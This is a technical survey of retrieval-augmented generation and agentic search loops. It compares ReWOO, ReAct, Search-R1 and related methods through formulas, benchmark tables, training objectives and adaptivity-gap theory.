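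A good planner could make this failure less likely by searching for "E2 software". One of the paper's sample plans similarly adds "film version" to a placeholder for the name of a comic book. But this works only if the plan accounts for the ambiguity in advance. Another sample succeeds largely by luck. Its first search, for the singer Melanie C, finds no article. The next step prompts a language model to say who featured on one of her singles. The model still answers correctly, presumably from memory, and the rest of the plan runs as written.

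### What planning first gains and costs

Xu and colleagues compared ReWOO with ReAct, the loop by Yao and colleagues in which the model sees each result before choosing the next step. The results below, from 2023, are for GPT-3.5 on 1,000 HotpotQA questions. GPT-4 judged accuracy by meaning rather than exact wording.

| Method | Accuracy | Exact match | Tokens per question | Cost of 1,000 questions |
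|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReWOO | 42.4% | 30.4% | 1,986 | $3.97 |
| ReAct | 40.8% | 32.2% | 9,795 | $19.59 |
| Written reasoning, no search | 41.6% | 22.4% | 482 | $0.96 |

The saving in tokens is large and easy to explain. The model behind ReAct keeps no memory between calls, so the harness has to send everything again at each step. If each letter stands for a length in tokens, the total input for k steps is

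$$N_{\text{loop}} = k(C + S + Q) + \sum_{j=1}^{k-1}(k-j)(T_j + A_j + O_j)$$

where C is the instructions, S the worked examples and Q the question, while T, A and O are the thought, action and result at each step. ReWOO calls the planner once and the solver once, so its total is roughly

$$N_{\text{plan}} \approx 2C + 2Q + S + \sum_{j=1}^{k}(P_j + E_j)$$

where P is a step of the plan and E its result. Take five steps of 200 tokens each, with 300 tokens of instructions, 600 of examples and 100 for the question. The loop needs 5×1,000 + 200×(4+3+2+1) = 7,000 input tokens, and the plan needs 600 + 200 + 600 + 1,000 = 2,400. The gap widens as the number of steps grows.

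The evidence that ReWOO is more accurate is much weaker. A lead of 1.6 points on 1,000 questions could easily be chance, and ReAct was ahead by exact match. GPT-4 judged the model about as accurate when it reasoned without searching, so neither system gained much from its searches. Over six test collections, ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens than ReAct. It was also more accurate on all six, by an average of 2.6 points when calculated from the individual scores, although the paper's text gives 4.4.

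Xu and colleagues read 100 failures of each system to find out why the plan had done so well. When a tool failed, ReAct often tried a second one, went back to the first when that failed too, and continued until it ran out of space. It hit GPT-3.5's limit of 4,096 tokens in 18 of its failures, while none of ReWOO's failures did. Current models have much higher limits, so that part of ReWOO's advantage has probably shrunk. ReWOO had more failures in which the search returned nothing useful (29 against 20) and more in which the solver missed an answer that was there (11 against 3).

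The ReWOO paper also reports a test in which every tool returned "No evidence found." ReAct's accuracy fell to zero, while ReWOO still answered 13.2% of the questions correctly. ReWOO carried on with a useless plan, and its solver presumably answered some questions from memory, so its higher score doesn't show that it handles failure well.

A fixed plan also lets a team train the planner separately, because the planner never handles search results. Xu and colleagues found that models with 7 billion parameters could match GPT-3.5 as planners on three of the collections. Some designers plan first for security, since text on a retrieved page cannot add steps to a finished plan. But planning first works badly when the model knows little about its surroundings. Xu and colleagues give the example of a household task in which a vase could be in any of dozens of drawers, shelves and cabinets. The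 planner cannot look first, so it has to write a step for each one.

In *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions*, McCleary and Ghawaly (2026) asked six models to write a research plan before searching and measured the effect on 467 HotpotQA questions. Accuracy rose by an average of 5.69 points. The gain was 10.87 points for Qwen 3 14B but only 0.17 for OpenAI's o4-mini, possibly because o4-mini already reasons at length before it acts. These results show that planning can help a search loop. They do not test whether a plan can replace the loop, as in ReWOO's design, because the models still saw each result and could depart from their plans.

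McCleary and Ghawaly also had the models stop periodically to review their progress. On 2WikiMultihopQA, adding these reviews to the plan raised o4-mini's accuracy from 38.1% to 63.2% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, from 35.8% to 20.6%.

### Who makes each decision

In the table below, "shared" means that a model produces something, such as a sentence, a grade or a probability, and a rule set by the designer turns it into a step. Designers are most reluctant to give up the decision about what to do after reading a result. Among these designs, only the search loop leaves that decision to the model, so the column for that decision is the most relevant to whether control over the next step is what makes a system an agent.

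| Design | Whether to search | What to ask | What to do after reading the result | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-search pipeline | Designer | Designer | Designer | Designer |
| Trained rewriter | Designer | Model | Designer | Designer |
| Adaptive-RAG | Model, once per question | Designer, or as in IRCoT on the longest route | Designer | Designer, or as in IRCoT on the longest route |
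| Self-RAG | Shared: the model's token and the designer's threshold | Shared: the user's input and the model's last sentence | Shared: the model's grades and the designer's weights | Model, by ending its answer |
| CRAG | Designer | Designer | Shared: a model's grades and two fixed branches | Designer |
| IRCoT | Designer | Shared: the model's last sentence of reasoning | Designer | Shared: the model's "answer is:" or eight steps |
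| FLARE | Shared: the model's probabilities and the designer's threshold | Shared: the model's draft, without its doubtful words | Designer | Model, by ending its answer |
| ReWOO | Model, before any result | Model, before any result, with placeholders | Designer: the system follows the plan | Model, before any result |
| Search loop such as ReAct | Model | Model | Model | Model, up to a limit in the harness |

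## Loops in which the model chooses each step, and how they are trained

WebGPT was already a full search loop in 2021, in which the model could choose any step the harness supported. At each step, the harness gave GPT-3 a written summary of the session, containing the question, the visible part of the current page, the extracts quoted so far and the number of actions left. The model issued one command, then started afresh from a new summary. For training, Nakano and colleagues supplemented the 6,000 human demonstrations with about 21,500 comparisons in which people chose the better of two answers, and they trained a second model to predict those choices. Their best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the second model rated highest. On questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, raters preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators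 56% of the time.

A year later, ReAct ran a loop without special training. Yao and colleagues put a few worked examples into the prompt of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and had the model write down its reasoning between commands. Most later search loops follow the same pattern.

### The loop, written out

Yao and colleagues defined the loop in general terms. At step t the system has a context, which is the record of everything so far:

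$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Each o is an observation, which is text the model receives from outside, and each a is an action. In question answering, the first observation is the question. A policy, written π(a_t | c_t), gives the probability of each possible next action given the context c_t. In a search loop, the policy is the language model.

In the formula for a rewriting pipeline, the queries depended only on the question. Here the context includes every earlier result, so any of them can affect the next query. The formula does not guarantee that they will, because a model that always ran the same three searches would also count as a policy.

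ReAct's addition was a second kind of action. If A is the set of commands that the harness can run and L is the set of all possible texts, the model may choose from both:

$$\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$$

An action from L is a thought. The harness does not run it and nothing comes back, so its only effect is to lengthen the context:

$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$$

A thought changes nothing in the world, but it becomes part of the context and so can change what the model does next. In the worked examples, thoughts break a question into parts, pick a fact out of a long result, do simple arithmetic (such as noting that 1844 is earlier than 1989) or suggest another search when one has failed.

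As a program, the loop is short:

```
context = instructions + worked examples + question
for step in 1 .. N:                        # designer sets N
    thought, action = model(context)       # model writes both
    if action is finish[answer]:
        return answer                      # model ends the loop
    if action is on the tool list:         # designer sets the list
        result = run(action)               # designer sets what comes back
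    else:
        result = "invalid action"
    context = context + thought + action + result
return no answer                           # or a fallback the designer wrote
```

In this program, the model produces only the thought and the action, and the designer decides everything else. Yao and colleagues set N at seven steps for HotpotQA and five for FEVER, a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia, because more steps did not improve the results. They gave the model three tools. "Search" took the name of a Wikipedia article and returned its first five sentences or, if no article had that name, five similar titles. "Lookup" returned the next sentence on the page that contained a given phrase, like the find command in a browser. "Finish" submitted the answer.

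These tools were much weaker than an ordinary retriever, which can find a passage without being given the title of its article. Yao and colleagues chose them to imitate how a person uses Wikipedia and to force the model to work out what to look up. This makes ReAct's scores hard to compare with those of a pipeline that searches 21 million passages.

### The Apple Remote question in a loop

ReAct's run on the Apple Remote question took four steps. The table paraphrases the model's thoughts.

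| Step | Thought | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the remote and find the program it was made for | Search for "Apple Remote" | The start of the article, which names Front Row |
| 2 | The program is Front Row, so find out what else controls it | Search for "Front Row" | No article with that title, and a list of similar ones |
| 3 | There is no such article, so try the one about the software | Search for "Front Row (software)" | The start of the article, which lists the Apple Remote and the keyboard function keys |
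| 4 | The other device is the keyboard function keys | Finish | The answer goes to the user |

After the first result, the model planned to read an article called "Front Row" and answer from it, but the second search failed because no article had exactly that name. The list of similar titles included "Front Row (software)", so the model searched for that instead. This is a simple case of replanning that neither ReWOO nor IRCoT would have allowed.

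The failed search was also useful, because the model could not have had the exact title in advance and got it from the error message. It is therefore hard to judge from a step's result alone whether the step was wasted, which makes it harder to reward good steps in training.

The designer also influenced the correction, through the prompt. One of the six worked examples in ReAct's HotpotQA prompt asks about the elevation of an area on the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" shows that the name covers two regions, and the next search is for "High Plains (United States)". The model therefore had an example of almost the same move in its prompt when it searched for "Front Row (software)". It still had to recognize that the move applied and choose the right title from the list, but the run is weaker evidence of independent problem-solving than it first appears.

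Yao and colleagues ran the same question in three other ways. Asked directly, PaLM gave a wrong answer. With written reasoning but no search, it said that Apple designed the remote for Apple TV, then named devices that control Apple TV. With search but no written thoughts, it made the same three searches, including the corrected one, then answered "yes", which is the wrong kind of answer. So on this question the model changed its search without writing down a reason. The thoughts seem to have helped with the last step, combining the results with the question.

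Another loop failed on nearly the same question, which shows that a model able to search for more evidence can still misread what it finds. The documentation of DSPy, a software library for building programs around language models, includes a ReAct-style run in which the model could search for passages by query instead of by title. The model concluded that the Apple Remote and the Siri Remote can control Front Row, the same mistake that Command-R made in *ALR²*.

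### ReAct's results in 2022

The figures below are for PaLM with 540 billion parameters. "Reasoning, majority vote" means the model reasoned through each question 21 times without searching, and the system took the most common answer.

| Method | HotpotQA, exact match | FEVER, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Reasoning, no search | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Reasoning, majority vote | 33.4% | 60.4% |
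| Search, no thoughts | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| ReAct, then majority vote if it fails | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote, then ReAct if votes are split | 34.2% | 64.6% |
| Best systems trained on the task | 67.5% | 89.5% |

On HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than reasoning without search, and worse than answering directly. It did better on FEVER, where a true claim and a false one may differ only in a small detail that the model is unlikely to have memorized exactly. Adding thoughts to search improved results on both collections, but only by about two points. No result in the table came close to those of systems trained on tens of thousands of examples.

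The two combined methods did best. The designer wrote the rules for switching between methods, although Yao and colleagues wrote that the model decides when to switch. One combination switches to the majority vote when ReAct has not answered within its step limit. The other switches to ReAct when no answer wins at least half of the votes. The second rule resembles FLARE's threshold, because in both cases code starts a search when the model's output indicates uncertainty.

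Yao and colleagues read 50 correct and 50 incorrect HotpotQA runs from each of two methods, ReAct and reasoning alone, to see why the loop had not done better. With reasoning alone, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of failures and appeared in 14% of correct answers, compared with 0% and 6% for ReAct. But reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for reasoning alone. In one common error, the model repeated its previous thought and action until it ran out of steps. The team suspected the cause was always taking the most probable next token, since a context that already contains a repeated step may make another repetition likely.

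Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed a search that returned nothing useful. Yao and colleagues found that the model had trouble recovering from these searches and wording a new query. The failed search in the Apple Remote run was easier to recover from because the error message contained the title the model needed, while an empty or irrelevant result gives no such hint. These percentages come from small samples, but they suggest that in 2022 the model was often weakest at deciding what to do after a bad result, which is where a loop is supposed to help.

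ReAct had its clearest successes outside question answering. ALFWorld is a text game about household tasks, sometimes with 50 or more places to look for an object. ReAct completed 71% of its tasks with the best of six prompts and 57% on average, while the version without thoughts completed 45%. A version whose thoughts only described the current state and what remained to be done reached just 53% with its best prompt. ReAct's fuller thoughts also included smaller goals and guesses about where an object was likely to be. On WebShop, a simulated online store, ReAct bought a fully suitable product 40% of the time, ten points more than without thoughts. Expert humans managed 59.6%, and they looked at more products and reworded their searches far more often.

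Smaller models could learn to choose steps in a search loop by training on successful runs, but worked examples in a prompt were not enough. When prompted, the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM did worse with ReAct than with any of the three simpler methods. Yao and colleagues then trained these models to reproduce 3,000 ReAct runs in which the full-sized model had reached a correct answer. After this training, ReAct became the best of the four methods. The trained 8-billion model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion model, and the trained 62-billion model beat every prompting method on the full-sized model.

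### Training on the final answer

A smaller model trained to copy examples learns the habits of whatever produced them, including the wasteful ones. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model's own successful attempts, without using examples. Ma and colleagues trained their query rewriter this way, but it never saw a search result. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a whole search loop.

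The prompt instructs the model to reason every time it gets new information, and to put any query between one pair of markers and its answer between another, as an example in *Am I on the Right Track?* (Tian, Fang and colleagues, 2025) shows. It also allows the model to search as many times as it wants, but in the training runs Jin and colleagues capped each attempt at four actions. Each search added the top three passages to the context.

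Tian and colleagues show an example in which a model is asked who will take the throne after the queen dies. The model first searched with the question as written and found an article on the succession to the British throne. It then wrote that the heir apparent would succeed and that it needed to find out who Elizabeth II's heir apparent was. After a second search, it answered "Charles, Prince of Wales". This counts as correct because the question comes from Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries that predates the queen's death in 2022. The model would have received the same score if it had remembered Charles from training and not needed either search.

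Training looks for the model parameters that maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x; \mathcal{R})}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x; \mathcal{R}) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x; \mathcal{R})\big]$$

Here x is a question from the training set D, and y is a trajectory, the full record of thoughts, queries and results that leads to one answer. The model π_θ produces it together with the search engine 𝓡. The first term is the average reward. The second is the same penalty for drift as in the rewriter's training, with π_ref as the starting version of the model. The reward itself is about as plain as it could be:

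$$r(x, y) = \mathrm{EM}(a_{\text{pred}}, a_{\text{gold}})$$

As before, EM is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. This reward has no term for the searches, whereas the rewriter's reward had a separate term for whether the retrieved text contained the answer.

One complication is that the model did not write all of its own trajectory. Some of the tokens are Wikipedia passages that the harness pasted in. If training treated them like the rest, it would teach the model to make those passages more or less likely, as though it had chosen to write them. Jin and colleagues therefore left them out of the loss, the quantity that training works on. For one trajectory the main part of the objective is

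$$\frac{1}{\sum_t I(y_t)} \sum_t I(y_t)\, \min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

The mask I(y_t) is 1 if the model wrote token t and 0 if the token came from a search. The advantage A_t is positive when the outcome was better than expected and negative when it was worse. The ratio ρ_t compares the token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote it. When the advantage is positive, raising this ratio increases the training objective, but only up to 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, there is no further gain once the token has become 20% more likely, which keeps one lucky attempt from changing the model too much. Retrieved passages stay in the context and affect what the model writes next, but the mask keeps the model from being trained to produce them.

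Training with the mask raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average exact match across seven test collections from 34.3% to 43.1%.

| Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | Average of seven collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 13.4% | 18.3% | 18.1% |
| One search with the question | 34.9% | 29.9% | 30.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, no search | 29.7% | 24.2% | 27.6% |
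| Trained to copy its own successful search runs | 36.0% | 33.1% | 34.8% |
| Search-R1 | 48.0% | 43.3% | 43.1% |

Search-R1's average is nearly 13 points above the fixed pipeline's, a much better result for a loop than anything in ReAct's table. But the pipeline used a model that had not been trained for the task, so the gain reflects both the training and the loop. The results on the two collections suggest that the training contributed a lot. Most questions in Natural Questions can be answered with one good search, unlike those in HotpotQA. If the main benefit had come from searching again after reading a result, the gain over a single search should have been much larger on HotpotQA, but it was 13.4 points there and 13.1 on Natural Questions. Some of the improvement may just be that the model learned to give short answers in the official wording. Training without search also helped considerably,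 raising the average from 18.1% to 27.6%. A fairer test would give the fixed pipeline the same kind of training on the same questions.

The loop also depends on its retriever. Tian and colleagues ran Search-R1 and a similar system, R1-Searcher, on 3,610 Natural Questions queries with three different retrievers. With better retrievers, the systems gave better answers after fewer rounds of searching. Some repeated searches may therefore compensate for poor results, and a better retriever can shorten a trajectory without any change to the model.

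### Which search earned the reward?

A single score at the end says nothing about the steps in between. Jin and colleagues also trained with a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which makes the problem easy to see. The model attempts the same question several times, and each attempt's advantage is its reward compared with those of the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

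G is the number of attempts and std is their standard deviation, a measure of spread. Every token the model wrote in attempt i gets the same advantage. Suppose four attempts at the Apple Remote question go like this:

| Attempt | Searches | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Apple Remote; Front Row (software) | Keyboard function keys | 1 | +1 |
| B | Apple Remote; iTunes; Apple TV; Front Row (software) | Keyboard function keys | 1 | +1 |
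| C | Apple Remote; Front Row (software) | Siri Remote | 0 | −1 |
| D | None | iPod | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives the advantages in the last column. In attempt B, the searches for iTunes and Apple TV didn't help find the answer, but training makes them more likely, along with the searches that did. In attempt C, the model made the same searches as in attempt A but misread the result, so training makes those good searches less likely.

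The errors partly cancel over thousands of questions. A search that helps will turn up more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so training tends to strengthen it. A search that has no effect on the answer will turn up about equally in both, so training does not consistently strengthen or weaken it. The model can therefore keep making any number of useless searches, as long as they do not use up its limit or fill its context with distracting text. When all attempts at a question fail, or all succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

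The main Search-R1 results come from another algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), which trains a second network to predict the final reward from each point in the trajectory. The advantage can then differ from token to token. But this network also has to learn the value of a search from final rewards alone.

Rewards for individual steps supply more evidence, and this requires someone to define a good step. *HiPRAG* (2025) does so by checking whether each search was needed. For every search in a trajectory, the training system gives the model the same query without the retrieved passages. If another language model judges that the two answers are equivalent, the search was unnecessary. For every step without a search, a language model checks whether what the first model wrote was true. If it was false, the first model should have searched. An attempt that ends with a correct answer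 in the right format earns a bonus in addition to its usual reward:

$$\text{bonus} = \lambda_p \, \frac{N_{\text{good}}}{N}$$

N is the number of steps, N_good is the number that pass the relevant check, and λ_p sets the size of the bonus. Attempt B would now earn less than attempt A if the model could have answered B's iTunes query from memory. Attempt C would still earn nothing for its good searches, because the bonus requires a correct final answer. Otherwise, the model might learn to take steps that pass the checks and neglect the question.

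The method cut the share of unnecessary searches to 2.3%, from more than 27% with earlier training methods, and also reduced the opposite error, failing to search when a search was needed. Average accuracy was 67.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model, but this figure is not comparable with Search-R1's because it counts any answer that contains the official one as correct. The definition of an unnecessary search is also debatable. A search that confirms something the model already knew doesn't raise the score of a short answer, but it gives the user a passage to check. A model trained to skip such searches will more often state facts without a source, which retrieval was partly meant to prevent.

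*Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (2025), or IGPO, measures instead how far each step moved the model towards the right answer. After every step, the training system calculates how probable the model finds the correct answer given what it has read so far. The reward for the step is the change:

$$r_t = p_\theta(a^{*} \mid q, h_t) - p_\theta(a^{*} \mid q, h_{t-1})$$

Here a\* is the correct answer, q is the question and h_t is the history up to step t. The final answer receives its own reward, as before. Suppose that in the original Apple Remote run the probability of "keyboard function keys" starts at 0.05, rises to 0.10 after the model reads about the remote, stays there after the failed search for "Front Row", and jumps to 0.70 after the model reads the article on the software. The three searches then receive rewards of 0.05, 0 and 0.60.

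This gives the model something to learn from even when every attempt ends in a wrong answer, and IGPO reached higher accuracy than outcome-only training with fewer examples. The numbers also show its weakness with multi-hop questions. The first search receives almost no reward, although the third was impossible without it, and the failed search receives none, although it supplied the exact title. To address this, IGPO passes part of each later reward back to the steps before it. The first two searches then receive part of the 0.60, but a pointless search for iTunes in the same position would too.

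Both methods need the correct answer during training, and they are easiest to apply when that answer is a few words long. A comparison of heat-pump subsidies in six countries, for example, has no official answer to match. Suitable training questions are scarce even when the answers are short, because most public collections contain questions that need only one or a few searches, and the harder collections tend to be small and meant for testing.

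### Two research systems in use

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described a product that runs long searches and writes a report. Their accounts are informative about design but less reliable about quality, because both companies were selling the products.

OpenAI's announcement of deep research described a single model, a version of its o3 reasoning model adapted for browsing the web and analyzing data. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning on difficult tasks that required a browser and a programming tool. According to OpenAI, the model learned to plan and carry out a search of many steps, and to backtrack or react when it found something unexpected. The same model therefore plans, searches and writes. OpenAI gave a running time of five to 30 minutes but published no rule for when a search should end. A model trained this way presumably learns when to stop, within limits on time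 and cost that the harness sets. OpenAI also warned that the system could fail to tell authoritative sources from rumors and often did not convey how uncertain it was. Rewarding correct final answers would not necessarily fix either problem.

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes how Anthropic divided the work between several models. A lead model reads the user's request, writes a plan and saves it outside its context, because the harness cuts the context if it grows past 200,000 tokens. It then starts other models, called subagents, usually three to five at once, and gives each one part of the question. Each subagent runs its own search loop in its own context and sends back its findings. The lead model reads them and decides whether to finish or to revise the plan and start more subagents. When it finishes, a separate model matches the claims in the report to sources.

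This makes two loops, one inside the other. To the lead model, a subagent is a kind of search tool that takes a written task and returns a summary, which is an observation in ReAct's formula. The arrangement suits questions with independent parts, such as finding the board members of many companies, but is poorly suited to multi-hop questions such as the Apple Remote one. Anthropic also noted that the lead model waited for every subagent in a group to finish before it took its next step. It could change its plan between groups but could not redirect a subagent during an unproductive search.

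In Anthropic's internal test, a system with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents scored 90.2% higher than Claude Opus 4 working alone. It also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent uses about four times as many. Anthropic found that the number of tokens explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Much of the gain may therefore come from reading more pages, which other designs could also do.

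Anthropic's early versions had trouble deciding how much to search. Some started 50 subagents for a simple question, and others kept looking for sources that did not exist. The engineers responded by adding guidelines to the lead model's prompt: one subagent and three to ten tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. *Adaptive-RAG* similarly sorts questions by difficulty, but its code enforces the chosen route. Anthropic's guidelines are only text in the lead model's context, so the model can depart from them whether or not the results justify it.

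## What it is worth to see a result before choosing the next query

A search loop takes more computation than a single search because the model runs again after every result. The extra computation is worthwhile only if seeing the results leads to better queries. Researchers who study decisions under uncertainty measure the possible gain with the adaptivity gap, which compares the best plan that can react to results with the best plan fixed in advance.

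### The adaptivity gap

The measure applies to any task in which someone pays to uncover facts one at a time. Bradac, Singla and Zuzic (2019), in *(Near) Optimal Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Multi-Value Probing*, start from kidney exchange, where it takes an expensive test to find out whether a possible match will work and the budget covers only some of the tests. One strategy is to choose all the tests beforehand. Another is to choose each test after seeing the earlier results, which amounts to a decision tree with a branch for every possible result. For a family of problems, the gap is

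$$\text{adaptivity gap} = \sup_{\text{problems}} \frac{\sup_{T}\, \mathbb{E}[\text{value of } T]}{\sup_{S}\, \mathbb{E}[\text{value of } S]}$$

Here T is a decision tree, S is a fixed set of tests, and 𝔼 is the average over everything that might turn out to be true. "Sup" means the largest value, or the limit that the values approach if there is no largest. The outer sup is taken over all problems, so the gap measures the most that reacting to results can help. A gap of 1 means that reacting never helps. If every plan has to reach the same goal, the gap is instead a ratio of costs, with the fixed plan's cost in the numerator.

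Suppose a question has three hops. You know the first page, which points to one of 50 possible second pages. Each second page points to one of its own 50 possible third pages, and that third page has the answer. A loop needs three look-ups. A plan that lists its pages beforehand needs 1 + 50 + 2,500 = 2,551 to guarantee finding the answer, or about 850 times as many. If it is limited to three look-ups, it has a 1 in 2,500 chance of including the right second and third pages.

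Suppose you have to identify one of 1,024 items by asking yes-or-no questions. You can choose each question to halve the remaining possibilities and finish after ten, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. You can also write all ten questions beforehand. If you number the items from 0 to 1,023 in ten-digit binary, you can ask of each digit whether it is a 1. The answers give you the item's number, so waiting to see each answer before choosing the next question gains nothing.

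That result depends on being able to ask any question. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, analyze a version in which you can only ask whether the number is at least some value. Halving still takes ten questions, but a fixed list must include all 1,023 possible thresholds to always work, because each pair of neighboring numbers is separated by only one threshold. They prove that the fixed list also does poorly on average, with at most a one-half chance of having identified the number after a quarter of the questions. With n possible questions, the gap between the fixed list and halving grows at least in proportion to n/log n.

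In retrieval, the value of seeing a result first also depends on the search tool. ReAct's tool opened one Wikipedia article by its title, so each look-up covered a tiny part of the collection, as in the three-hop chain. A retriever that ranks the whole collection can sometimes find both pages for the Apple Remote question with one query, in which case the system doesn't need the first page to find the second.

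A large adaptivity gap is a reason to let results affect the next query, but not necessarily to let the model choose the next step. ReWOO's up-front plan could solve the three-hop chain in three look-ups, because the harness fills in each page's name when it arrives, and a designer-written loop such as IRCoT could do the same. Both are reactive by the definition above, although the model never decides to change the plan.

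### When reacting can at most double the value

Bradac and colleagues proved that the gap is exactly 2 for a large family of problems that meet the following conditions. The results of different tests must be independent of each other. Extra findings must never lower the total value, and each must add less the more you already have, a property called submodularity. If the rules allow a sequence of tests, they must also allow you to stop partway through it.

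The proof turns the best decision tree into a fixed plan. You simulate a run through the tree with made-up results, drawn with the same probabilities as real ones, and then carry out every test on that path for real. At each step, the made-up result and the real one have the same expected value. A strategy that could collect both the made-up and the real results would do at least as well as the tree, but because of diminishing returns, it would get at most twice the value of the real results alone. The fixed plan therefore gets at least half the tree's value.

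Bradac and colleagues also constructed a problem in which the ratio comes as close to 2 as you like. The tests are divided into groups, and only the first success in each group counts. A reactive plan moves to the next group as soon as a test succeeds, while a fixed plan has the number of attempts for each group set in advance.

Gathering separate facts for a survey roughly fits these conditions. If a user wants evidence on heat-pump subsidies in six countries, each new page about a country probably adds less than the one before, and a well-chosen batch of searches may do almost as well as a loop. A multi-hop question does not fit them, because the value of a page can rise with what you have already read. The page on Front Row is worth little until you know that Front Row is the program in question. Without diminishing returns, the gap between a loop and a fixed batch has no upper limit.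 *Secretary, Prophet, and Stochastic Probing via Big-Decisions-First* (2026) proves that the gap can also grow with the number of items n, at least as fast as (log n / log log n)², when there are complicated rules about which items you may test and which finds you may keep together.

These results concern the best possible plans, and a language model in a loop may be far from the best decision tree. Golovin and Krause show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can reliably come close to the best tree in general. Bradac and colleagues point out that fixed plans are often easier to find. Fixed plans can also run all their searches at once. The gap is therefore an upper limit on what a loop can gain, and experiments are needed to measure how much of it a real model achieves.

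### Recovering from a failed search

Seeing results also lets a system retry failed searches, which the three-hop chain doesn't show because every look-up in it succeeds. Suppose a question takes five steps, each with a 90% chance of success, and one failure spoils the answer. All five succeed with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. If the system can retry each failed step once, and the retry also has a 90% chance of success, each step succeeds 99% of the time and all five succeed 95% of the time. The retries add only half a search per question on average.

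This works only if the system notices its failures. It also requires the second attempt to differ enough from the first that it does not fail for the same reason. If p is the chance that a step works the first time, d the chance that the system notices a failure, r the chance that a retry works and n the number of steps, then

$$P(\text{all steps succeed}) = \big[\,p + (1-p)\,d\,r\,\big]^{n}$$

| Failures the system notices | Retries that work | All five steps succeed |
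|---|---|---|
| None | Any share | 59% |
| Half | 90% | 75% |
| All | 30% | 70% |
| All | 90% | 95% |

The formula leaves out false alarms, in which the system replaces a good result with a worse one. As with the chain, a designer could write the retry into the program, using a grader like CRAG's to detect failures.

### A loop against a well-equipped pipeline

Search-R1's large lead over a single search came partly from its training. In *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026) compared a pipeline and a loop without special training for either. Their pipeline had a router, a rewriter based on HyDE, a retriever and a reranker. In the loop, the model had at most three turns, and at each one it could call the retriever or answer. They compared each of the pipeline's extra parts with what the model did in the loop instead of using that part.

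The four test collections were Natural Questions, the FEVER claims, FiQA's financial questions, and CQADupStack-English, where the task is to find earlier forum posts about the same point of English grammar. Queries had an average of 1.2 to 2.6 relevant documents, depending on the collection. Most of these tasks need only one good search, which favors the pipeline.

To test how well the systems decided whether to search, Ferrazzi and colleagues mixed on-topic queries for each collection with an equal number of off-topic ones, such as a cooking question sent to a financial database. They scored the systems by recall, the share of on-topic queries for which the system searched, and by F₁, which combines recall with precision, the share of the system's searches that were for on-topic queries. The loop beat the router on FiQA, with an F₁ of 98.8 against 95.7, and on the grammar forum, with 99.8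 against 96.6. On FEVER, the loop's F₁ was only 64.6 against the router's 87.9, and it searched for only 49.3% of the on-topic queries.

The paper attributes this low recall to the model often searching when it should not have, but unnecessary searches lower precision, not recall. If P is precision and R is recall, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1} = \frac{64.6 \times 49.3}{98.6 - 64.6} \approx 94\%$$

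The paper's plain pipeline, which always searches, has a recall of 100% and an F₁ of 66.7, which confirms that recall is the share of queries needing a search that got one. So the model searched for about half of the claims it should have checked and only about 3% of the off-topic queries. It searched too little, perhaps because it judged many claims from memory, and some of those judgments may have been correct. The paper also gives the difference in F₁ as 28.8 points, but its own scores give 23.3.

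Ferrazzi and colleagues next tested the query's wording. They measured ranking quality with NDCG@10, on the same 100-point scale that Gao and colleagues used for HyDE.

| Ranking quality (NDCG@10) | FiQA | Natural Questions | FEVER | Grammar forum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question as written | 45.3 | 43.7 | 66.2 | 45.8 | 50.3 |
| Pipeline, always rewrites | 43.5 | 43.9 | 81.1 | 42.8 | 52.8 |
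| Loop, model decides | 43.2 | 51.7 | 83.1 | 44.3 | 55.6 |

The loop's average is 2.8 points higher than the pipeline's, mostly because of Natural Questions. On FiQA and the grammar forum, both systems did slightly worse than a search using the original question. The loop's advantage does not depend on seeing results, because a model can decide whether and how to reword a question before the first search. A pipeline with a more flexible rewriter could probably match the loop.

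The third test came closest to measuring the value of seeing results before searching again. The pipeline fetched 20 documents and reranked them, while the model in the loop could search again if it judged the results inadequate. On FiQA and the grammar forum, the pipeline averaged 49.5 with rewriting and 48.0 without it. The loop averaged 43.9, below even the plain pipeline's 45.5. The model searched again in only 10% of cases, and when it did, 53% of the documents were the same as before. In terms of the recovery formula, the loop detected few failures, and its retries were far from independent of its first attempts. The prompt may have contributed, since it included instructions not to repeat actions unnecessarily and to answer once relevant documents had appeared.

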